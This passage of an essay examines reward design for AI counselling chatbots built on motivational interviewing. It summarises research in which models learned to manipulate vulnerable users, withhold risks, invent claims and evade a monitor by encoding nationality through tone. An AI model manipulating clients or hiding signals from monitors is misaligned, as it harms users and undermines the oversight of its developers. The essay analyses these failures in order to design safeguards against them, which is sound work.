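If the reward counts all changes, one-sided evoking scores higher than the balanced conversation, 75 to 54. If it subtracts unsuitable changes from suitable ones, the balanced conversation scores higher, 46 to 35. Using one-sided evoking with everyone produces 5 more suitable changes than the balanced conversation but also 16 more unsuitable ones, so it is worth doing only if an unsuitable change does less than about a third as much harm as a suitable change does good.

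The last row describes a counsellor who can tell the two groups apart and steers only those the change would suit. This approach has the best subtracted score of the three, but it would still score well below steering everyone under a reward that counts changes. So making the model a better judge of its clients wouldn't solve the problem, because it would have no incentive to use that judgment for their benefit.

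The answer also depends on the behavior. If the proportions who change in each group stay the same, steering everyone gives better results on both scores once the change suits more than about 83 clients in 100. Quitting smoking probably suits well over that number, while leaving a marriage surely suits fewer. An outcome reward that did little harm in a smoking chatbot could therefore do a great deal of harm in a relationship chatbot built the same way.

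Waiting longer before counting changes reduces the advantage of steering but may not remove it. Suppose the reward counts only changes that last a year, all the suitable changes last, and half the unsuitable ones lapse. Steering still scores higher, by 65 to 52. Even if every unsuitable change lapsed, it would score higher by 55 to 50, and 20 people would have spent part of a year on a change that was wrong for them.

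Real counselors may have much less influence than this. In the trials that removed the steering from MI, drinkers mostly cut down by about the same amount without it. But a smaller gap in the same direction would still favor steering, because training can compare many thousands of conversations and small advantages can add up.

A program can count change talk before a conversation ends, while finding out whether someone is still sober takes months, so developers might also be tempted to train a model on change talk instead of behavior. But change talk predicts behavior only weakly, and counsellors can influence it much more easily. A model trained on it might become very good at getting people to say they will change without helping them do it.

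### A coach trained on its own conduct

*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest existing system, an MI coach for goals such as exercise, diet and sleep. The coach was trained on scores for its own conduct, with no direct reward for whether a client changed.

Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, grades the coach's replies. It first classifies the client's state, for example as engaged, ambivalent or emotional. Then it labels each sentence of the coach's reply and scores the reply from 1 to 5 on cultivating change talk, softening sustain talk and empathy. Eight of its 17 labels are for errors, including leading questions, unsolicited advice and arguing for change.

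In one of the judge's worked examples, a client knows they should eat better but finds fast food the only thing they can manage after work. The coach calls fast food "a real lifeline" and then suggests preparing meals at weekends. The reply gets 4 for empathy because the coach understood the client, but only 2 on each of the other scores because the coach gave advice the client hadn't asked for and ignored their reasons for eating fast food.

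The rubric is less directive than its labels suggest. The usual scale for softening sustain talk, as *MIThinker* (2026) reproduces it, gives a 5 for "a marked and consistent effort to decrease" the client's language in favor of the status quo. Long and colleagues kept the name but made the score a measure of emotional safety, so a coach can earn a 5 by honoring the client's reasons for staying the same and leaving the client free to say no. For cultivating change talk, the judge also gives a 5 to a coach who reflects both sides to an ambivalent client. An even reflection would therefore probably score higher than the one Nadia's counsellor used.

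So this reward protects much of what an outcome reward would penalize, but it leaves out the standard manual's partnership score. The judge takes points off the safety score for lecturing, piling up questions or saying "you should". A coach could avoid all of that and still lead a client who wanted to talk about sleep into a plan for exercise. None of the three scores measures whether the plan is good for the client.

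Long and colleagues also had the coach continue the same conversation in several different ways and passed a discounted share of later scores back to earlier replies. They explain that an open question may score low at first but bring out change talk, which lets the coach score better afterwards. The client's response therefore affects the coach's reward. The incentive to draw out change talk is probably weak, because the coach can also score well by acknowledging both sides or reflecting a painful feeling.

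The simulated client was also trained, with the coach's scores reversed, so it learned to give replies that lowered the coach's score. The judge marks a coach down for asking about change when a client is upset, and over eight rounds the share of turns in which the client was mainly emotional rose from 13.5% to 82.5%. Long and colleagues had expected something like this and limited how far the client could drift from its original, realistic version. The result shows how quickly training exploits a scoring rule, even one that experts would find sensible.

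Practicing with the difficult client made the coach better. After twelve rounds, the coach averaged 4.25 against the client from round eight, while a coach that had practiced only with an unchanging client averaged 3.10. The main comparison was with GPT-5.5, given either the same short prompt or that prompt plus the judge's whole rubric.

| Coach | Average score (1 to 5) | Sentences the judge labeled as errors |
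|---|---|---|
| Trained with the difficult client | 4.24 | 0.33% |
| GPT-5.5 with the rubric | 3.99 | 12.54% |
| GPT-5.5 with the short prompt | 3.73 | 11.62% |
| The same coach before this training | 2.77 | 25.45% |

The trained coach scored highest on average with three of the four kinds of client, but most of its lead came from the client it had trained against. With emotional and resistant clients, which were not in its training, it beat GPT-5.5 with the rubric by less than a tenth of a point, and with ambivalent clients GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher. The coach's advantage in avoiding errors was much more consistent. With resistant clients, the judge found errors in 0.66% of its sentences and in about a quarter of GPT-5.5's.

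The judge that produced these results also supplied the training scores, so the results partly show that the coach learned to score well with that judge. An MI practitioner who compared 80 pairs of replies without seeing the scores agreed with the judge on 62 of them (77.5%). Agreement was 90% on pairs from the third round and 75% on pairs from the twelfth, perhaps because the replies had become harder to tell apart. All the clients were simulated, so nobody knows how real people would respond to this coach or whether they would exercise more.

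### What models learned when the reward was influence

Other researchers have rewarded models for their effect on people, with worse results. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and approved of replies that encouraged them. The model's advice was almost entirely acceptable at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging them.

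Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users respond in this way. The model learned to identify them from descriptions of their character and gave nearly everyone else proper advice. This is worrying for MI because clients differ in how well they resist a counsellor. In the Danish sessions, Niklas repeatedly contradicted his therapist, while Olive mostly said yes. A model trained on outcomes could learn to push only clients like Olive, and a supervisor who sampled a few transcripts would probably see it treating clients like Niklas with respect.

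A third set of users, even closer to MI's usual clients, were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. In the simulation, those who did it had a good experience, which raised their later ratings of the chatbot. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic. Still, the model learned to leave out the bad consequences, and many more users went ahead. Nadia's counsellor also left out the hour with the wine, though for a much better purpose.

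The model's written reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Instructing such a model to be compassionate would be a poor safeguard, since its reasoning already described the advice as compassionate. Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers.

Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often missed the problem. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Filtering out bad conversations with another model helped in some settings, but in one it made the behavior subtler. A travel assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings stopped lying and began talking customers out of their trips.

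These users were simulated, and they rewarded advice they liked, which isn't the same as changing their behavior. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with real people, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with chatbots that were trying to persuade them. The researchers trained a model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

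With open models from Meta's Llama family, this moved people's opinions by an extra 2.32 points on a 100-point scale. It also lowered the chatbots' share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. With commercial models, the gain in persuasion was about 0.6 points.

The falsehoods may have been a side effect of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a chatbot to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't persuade people any better. Packing the conversation with claims did persuade people, and the conditions that produced the most claims tended to produce less accurate ones. An MI counsellor makes few factual claims, so an outcome reward would be more likely to distort which topics it follows up than what it says about them.

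The same pattern appears when the reward is money or attention. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

The more recent *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) looks at what happens when the other person is hard to persuade. Wei, Desai and colleagues had small models play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and rewarded them almost entirely for how far a simulated juror moved toward conviction. The prosecutor was supposed to use only the evidence on record, so inventions were easy to count.

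With a juror who started out 90% against conviction, the models went from about one invented claim per trial to more than six. They also pressed the juror more, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief." They did less of this with jurors who started out undecided. If the same holds for counselling, the most reluctant clients would get the most invented claims and the most pressure, and some of them are reluctant because the change is wrong for them.

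Sound arguments also persuaded the juror, but the models were not rewarded more for using them. The trained models also made up more claims when they played a nutritionist advising a patient who wanted more energy, a task they had never trained on. As training went on, they became worse at recognizing that their made-up claims were false. An AI counsellor with the same problem could mislead people even if an inspector found no deception in its reasoning.

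### Would an outcome reward favor a gentle counsellor?

A defender of outcome rewards could reply that courtroom tactics would fail in counselling. MI exists partly because pushing people often backfires, and training a model on results would discourage it from pushing too.

The best evidence for this comes from Miller's own research. In *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, 42 problem drinkers received a two-session check-up, with feedback given either in a confrontational style or in the client-centered style of MI. Confrontation produced more resistance, and clients who resisted more were drinking more a year later. The more counsellors confronted a client, the more that client drank at one year, with a correlation of 0.65.

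That is a strong correlation, but the trial was small and the counsellors may have confronted the least willing clients most. Miller and Rose describe supporting evidence from a study by Patterson and Forgatch, in which clients' resistance rose and fell as clinicians switched between directing and reflecting within a session. A model that got such quick feedback would soon learn to stop arguing.

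The trial also limits the argument, because drinking fell about equally with both styles. Training that rewarded only reductions in drinking would therefore have done little to favor MI as a whole. It might have removed the worst of the confrontation and left the rest of the counseling style to chance.

A gentle manner isn't always the most effective. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried a prompt based on deep canvassing, in which campaigners listen without judgment and invite people to talk about their own experience. It persuaded people less than a prompt that simply told the chatbot to be as persuasive as it could, and the prompt that asked for facts and evidence did best. A lecture may well change someone's political opinions but not their habit of drinking a bottle of wine every night. But a model trained on results would keep MI's manner only where it got the best results.

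In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the defender's prediction. They built simulated people who resist more when someone pressures them or repeats an argument. Some cling to a belief, some dislike being told what to do, and some are ambivalent. The ambivalent type is based partly on Miller and Rollnick's book. The topics included health care, money and personal relationships.

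In training, a small model earned 3 points if a simulated person fully accepted its proposal, lost 3 if they rejected it, and lost 1 if they stayed undecided. A judge's rating of its strategy could add or subtract up to 2 more. The model also earned points whenever the person moved toward accepting, which the researchers measured by asking the person three questions after each turn. They call this a process reward, but it scores the effect on the listener and measures little of how well the persuader behaved. One question was whether the persuader had understood the person's real worries, but none was about whether the person felt pressured.

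The defender's prediction largely came true. The model learned without instructions to ask people about their concerns first, and did so in about 80% of its opening turns. It then moved on to detailed plans and requests for a commitment. This looks a lot like MI's progression from engaging to planning.

The trained model's conversations led to full acceptance 52.5% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the best model that had only a prompt. Rejections didn't fall, and at 9.2% they were within the range of the other systems but higher than several. Most of the gain came from people who would otherwise have stayed undecided. After training, the model relied less on telling people that the choice was theirs and more on plans.

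Many of those people may have benefited from deciding, since someone can put off a useful medical test for years. But the reward did not depend on whether the proposal was good for them, and the penalty for leaving someone undecided applied equally to people with good reason to wait. Liu and colleagues say the ethical limits on such systems are still unsettled, and suggest that the reward could include a question about whether people felt pressured.

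An outcome reward could therefore protect clients from treatment that makes them resist, such as scolding, nagging and arguing. This protection is valuable, and many people don't get it from human helpers. But it doesn't extend to influence that clients don't notice or don't mind, because such influence doesn't lower the reward.

A model trained this way might treat Nadia better than her counsellor did in one respect. It would probably ask about her hour with the wine, since knowing what kept her drinking would help it change her behaviour. She might feel that someone had finally listened. The model would then use her answers to find the reply most likely to make her stop, and if she decided to keep both the hour and the wine, her decision would count as a failure.

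## Could the safeguards be built into an AI counsellor?

Nadia's decision to keep the wine counts as a failure only because the reward depends on what she does. An engineer could instead score how the counsellor treats her, or what she thinks of the conversation a year later. They could also prevent the model from making some choices.

### Scoring conduct

A process reward could give the model points for asking permission, exploring both sides and accepting a refusal. The model would then score the same whether a client kept drinking or stopped, so it would have no incentive to pressure the client. Long and colleagues' health coach, which was trained on scores of this kind, rarely lectured or argued.

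To apply the safeguards, a program has to recognize good conduct, but the outward form of such conduct is much easier to recognize than the substance. In the system that *MIThinker* describes, a small language model writes a private note before each reply, and a larger model uses the note to write the reply. The note covers what the client believes, wants, intends and feels, how much she trusts the counsellor, and which of eight techniques to use next, such as an open question or a simple reflection.

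Counsellors don't write down their thoughts as they work. The researchers therefore had a model work backwards from what counsellors said in 110 staged demonstrations of MI, producing about 31,000 reference notes that could have led to those remarks. They trained the small model to imitate the notes, and then rewarded it with up to three points for each note it wrote:

- One point if the note contains every required part.
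- Up to one point for agreeing with a reference note on the technique and on the five judgments about the client.
- Up to one point for sounding well reasoned to another model, which had learned from people's preferences about reasoning.

None of these points depends on whether the client changes. But a note that is complete and sounds sensible could earn the first point and most of the third, even if it is wrong about the client.

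Agreement with the reference notes is meant to prevent that, but it is a poor measure of steering. "You sleep badly when you drink" and "The wine is the only time you have to yourself" are both simple reflections, so the counsellor earns the same points for technique whichever half of Nadia's sentence it repeats. The references also come from demonstrations on topics such as drinking less and quitting smoking, where the counsellor already had a target, so a model that learns to match them also learns to steer as those counsellors did.

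Counselling experts checked the notes for 60 moments in conversations and judged about three quarters of the reference notes' claims about clients accurate. The trained model's notes were about as accurate. The reward must therefore sometimes penalize the model for describing a client more accurately than the reference note does. When GPT-4o wrote the replies, the finished system scored 3.17 out of 5 for partnership, compared with 4.07 for the good human demonstrations.

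The researchers also reported that the counsellor evoked motivation to change in 46.8% of simulated clients, compared with 31.5% for GPT-4o with a basic prompt. This success rate is a natural thing to measure, but a company that tried ten process rewards and kept the one with the highest success rate would still be selecting for outcomes.

If raters give points for "It's completely up to you", a model can learn to say it just before each attempt to persuade the client. A better approach would be to simulate clients who refuse for good reasons and score whether the counsellor drops the subject.

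Private notes might help a supervisor catch an AI counsellor that plans to ignore Nadia's hour alone. But rewarding notes for sounding reasonable makes them less trustworthy as evidence, and a model can get around a monitor without writing anything the monitor would flag. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash summarize invented loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accept or reject each applicant using only the summary. They set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalized any mention of it.

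After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it made better decisions than anyone could without knowing the applicant's nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In its summaries, it praised a Welsh teacher's "very low debt-to-income ratio" but warned that an English teacher with identical finances had very little disposable income. An AI counsellor that loses points for leading questions could similarly learn to lead clients through its tone.

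### Rewarding one reply at a time

The loan model learned this trick because its training credited the summary with the success of the decision that followed. Ordinary reinforcement learning does this at every step. It values a reply by its own reward, r₀, plus the rewards that come after it, usually shrinking later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

value of a reply = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

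If engineers set the discount factor γ to zero, the model learns only from the immediate reward, r₀. They call this myopic training.

Suppose an AI counsellor asks about Nadia's son early on, and her answer makes her easier to persuade half an hour later. Ordinary training would give the question some credit for the persuasion, making the model more likely to ask such questions in future. Myopic training gives the question no credit for that later effect, so the model has no incentive to weaken her resistance over a conversation or to make her dependent on it over months.

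It has no incentive to help her recover for good either, because whether she is still sober next year is also a later effect. "What will you do on the first Friday you really want a drink?" may be an unwelcome question today and a very useful one in a month. If clients rated each reply as it came, myopic training would reflect their annoyance at the question but not its later benefit, so reassurance would probably score better.

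Shortening the horizon can prevent some kinds of influence but encourage others, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the first conspiracy story, so the system loses 100 points, but the story changes him, and the system gains 100 points for each later one. The total becomes positive only with the third story, so a system that learns from one step at a time would never adopt this plan. Clickbait brings an immediate reward but reduces the user's trust later, so a system with a short horizon always chooses it, while one with a longer horizon may not.

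An AI counsellor could harm Nadia through a slow scheme like the one for Bob, or by telling her whatever pleases her at the time. Myopic training protects her only from the slow scheme.

### Approval from someone who looks ahead

Farquhar and colleagues propose a method, MONA, that would keep the protection without making the model entirely short-sighted. The model still learns from one step at a time, but the reward for each step includes an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later. The overseer could be a person, a panel or another model. For Nadia, an experienced counsellor might read the conversation up to the question about Friday, decide that planning for a bad evening is likely to help her, and award the points immediately, so that the training takes account of lasting recovery through the counsellor's forecast.

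The overseer must award the points before finding out what Nadia does. If the points depended on what she did, the model could again learn any strategy that produced the result, including ones the overseer didn't understand or would have rejected.

In the loan task, a model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its performance. In another task, a model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, it scored lower in training but wrote better programs, as measured by independent tests. A similar problem would arise in counselling if a model helped clients choose goals, earned points when they reached them, and learned to talk them into easy ones.

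These results are encouraging, but they come from tasks with only two steps, and a counselling session has dozens. Farquhar and colleagues also prove, for an idealized version of the method, that the model has no incentive to control later events or rewards. The model still has an incentive to make its current reply look good to the overseer, and they say MONA can't prevent flattery within a single reply.

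This matters a great deal for MI because a counsellor can steer a client in a single reply by repeating only half of what the client said. An overseer trained in directional MI might even approve of that reply, having been taught to reflect selectively. MONA would then prevent the model from inventing stranger ways of steering clients but preserve the ones the profession already uses.

The method also needs overseers who can tell what will help. Farquhar and colleagues accept that it may miss strategies that experts can't recognize as good, such as move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a blunder. Experts in counselling know much less about what works than Go players do. Even change talk predicts behavior only weakly, so an overseer's forecast from a single reply would be a rough guess. Rough guesses may still be useful. In a simple grid game, Farquhar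 and colleagues added a lot of random error to the approval and still got good behavior, but only by letting the model look further ahead.

If a company tried to improve the guesses by letting overseers see results, it would undo the method. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on how a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task, the model went back to signalling nationality through tone. Scoring Nadia's counsellor by whether a simulated Nadia quits would carry the same risk. Overseers could more safely learn from trials of human counsellors, because the model being trained had no part in those results.

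Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could monitor and correct. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be intolerable and the developers don't trust their monitor. Counselling seems to be such a case, since a monitor could easily miss a counsellor that mistreats only a few people, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did.

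### Asking the client afterwards

Instead of relying on an overseer, engineers could reward the counsellor if the client is glad of the conversation a year later. The appeal is that the counsellor would earn the reward if Nadia kept drinking wine and was content, but not if she gave it up and felt that someone had talked her into it.

But the counsellor can influence the preferences the client uses to judge it. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it helps her eat badly without guilt. Alice ends up satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help. Carroll and colleagues call a reward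 based only on a person's final view a "carte blanche" for influence, because the person's earlier views don't count.

Asking clients later is a good way to study MI, as long as the counsellor gains nothing from a yes. If the answer is used as the training reward, training favors whatever produces a yes, which might include convincing Nadia that she never needed an hour to herself. Explaining the method to her before asking wouldn't solve this, because a counsellor trained on her answer could also learn to prepare her for the explanation.

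Going by what clients want at the start avoids this problem but creates another. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a man called Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them without it. A counsellor who went by Nadia's first remarks might have agreed that she wasn't an alcoholic and stopped there.

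They compare eight possible objectives. The table applies five of them to Nadia.

| Whose view sets the reward | What it would protect | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's before counselling | The values she arrived with | It could hold her to a view of her drinking that she would have outgrown |
| Nadia's at each moment | How she feels during the process | The counsellor could make her easier to please |
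| Nadia's at the end | Her judgment in hindsight | The counsellor could talk her into being glad |
| Nadia's, as it would have developed without the counsellor | Her own development | Nobody can observe it, and it may be no wiser |
| Every view she could come to hold | Each of her possible selves | It may allow the counsellor to do nothing at all |

The last is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It permits influence only if the person would be at least as well off as without the system, judged by every set of preferences she could come to have. Helping a smoker who has wanted to stop for years might pass, but helping Nadia might not, because she could come to care more about her evenings with her son or more about her time alone. If nothing useful passes, Carroll and colleagues think developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

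They conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. They remain hopeful because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem. That is true, but a friend who helps Nadia hasn't learned from thousands of conversations which replies lead people to say they are glad.

### Choices to keep away from the model

None of these rewards determines who should choose the target. Black and Forsberg's reasons for not leaving that choice to individual practitioners apply at least as strongly to a model whose training may favor one answer.

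The client could choose the target, preferably on a form before the conversation begins. If she chooses during the conversation, the model can influence her choice and then appear to be simply following it. Even on a form, Rollnick's gambling client might have put down her husband's goal, and someone with an eating disorder might ask for help losing weight. An independent body could rule out dangerous targets and let clients choose among the rest. But it would judge targets by what suits most people, so it could approve cutting down on alcohol without knowing anything about Nadia's evenings.

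People should also write the disclosure, and the program should show it before the model's first message. It could read: "This program is designed to help people drink less. It will mostly ask about your reasons for cutting down." If the model wrote the disclosure, a reward based on outcomes would favor whichever wording put off the fewest clients. Many clients will skip the notice, so they should be able to ask about the aim later and get the same answer. Disclosure doesn't make an aim acceptable, since a jeweller's chatbot could disclose that its purpose is to sell diamonds.

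For decisions such as whether to have children, the program could switch to a neutral mode. Developers can test this mode more thoroughly than a clinic can test its staff. They could create simulated clients with equally strong reasons on each side, run each one through hundreds of conversations, and count the decisions. If 70% chose to have children, the model would probably be steering them. Simulated clients are poor substitutes for real ones, so the developers would also need to compare what real people decide after talking to different versions of the model.

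The model shouldn't decide by itself when to be neutral. If training rewards steering more than neutrality, the model will learn to treat very few questions as open. The independent body could list the decisions that call for neutrality, and clients could ask for it on other topics. Neutrality would need exceptions, since staying neutral with someone about to drive home drunk would fail Miller's waitress test.

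### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act already sets one external limit. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if these materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The rules for enforcing it have applied since 2 August 2026, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, by the law firm Abreu Advogados, a July 2026 regulation added further bans to the same article from 2 December 2026, including one on non-consensual intimate material.

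The non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* say that the ban covers unintended manipulation. They mention that a model may learn manipulative techniques because these can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. A company therefore couldn't defend a manipulative counsellor just by saying that it had only rewarded clients' quitting. It would have a better defence if the manipulation was incidental and it had taken suitable precautions.

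The guidelines list "misdirection" as a subliminal technique, in which a system draws attention to some content to keep people from noticing other content. Nadia's counsellor did something similar with her sleep and her wine. But this article bans the technique only if it is likely to do serious harm, and helping someone drink less is usually unlikely to.

In one of the European Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking. The Commission places it outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. In another example, a well-being chatbot exploits people's vulnerabilities to get them to exercise without rest or water, which could cause a heart attack. That chatbot is banned, even if its provider never intended the harm. An AI counsellor that manipulated a very heavy drinker into stopping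 suddenly, without medical help, could be banned for the same reason.

The ban thus does not cover hidden influence when the result is good, whereas Wilkinson and other critics of manipulation object to the means. This limit may be sensible for a ban with such large fines, but it makes the ban a weak substitute for the developers' rules. The ban might also not cover the jeweller's chatbot if customers lost only modest sums. The EU's consumer law is more likely to apply there because it has no threshold of significant harm.

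According to *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage of the Act published by the European Commission, the ban should not affect lawful psychological treatment of a mental disease if the treatment follows medical standards, for example by getting the patient's explicit consent. A clinic that treats alcohol dependence could probably rely on this, but it is less clear that a wellness app could. The passage also doesn't specify how much patients must know about the technique, so a signature agreeing to "counselling" might be considered enough.

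Separate transparency duties, including a duty to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm COBALT. The Commission's guidelines go further and treat explaining a system's objectives as a feature of lawful persuasion, which gives companies a reason to be open about them. But a company could comply with the duty by telling Nadia that her counsellor was a machine, without telling her that it had trained the machine to make her stop drinking.
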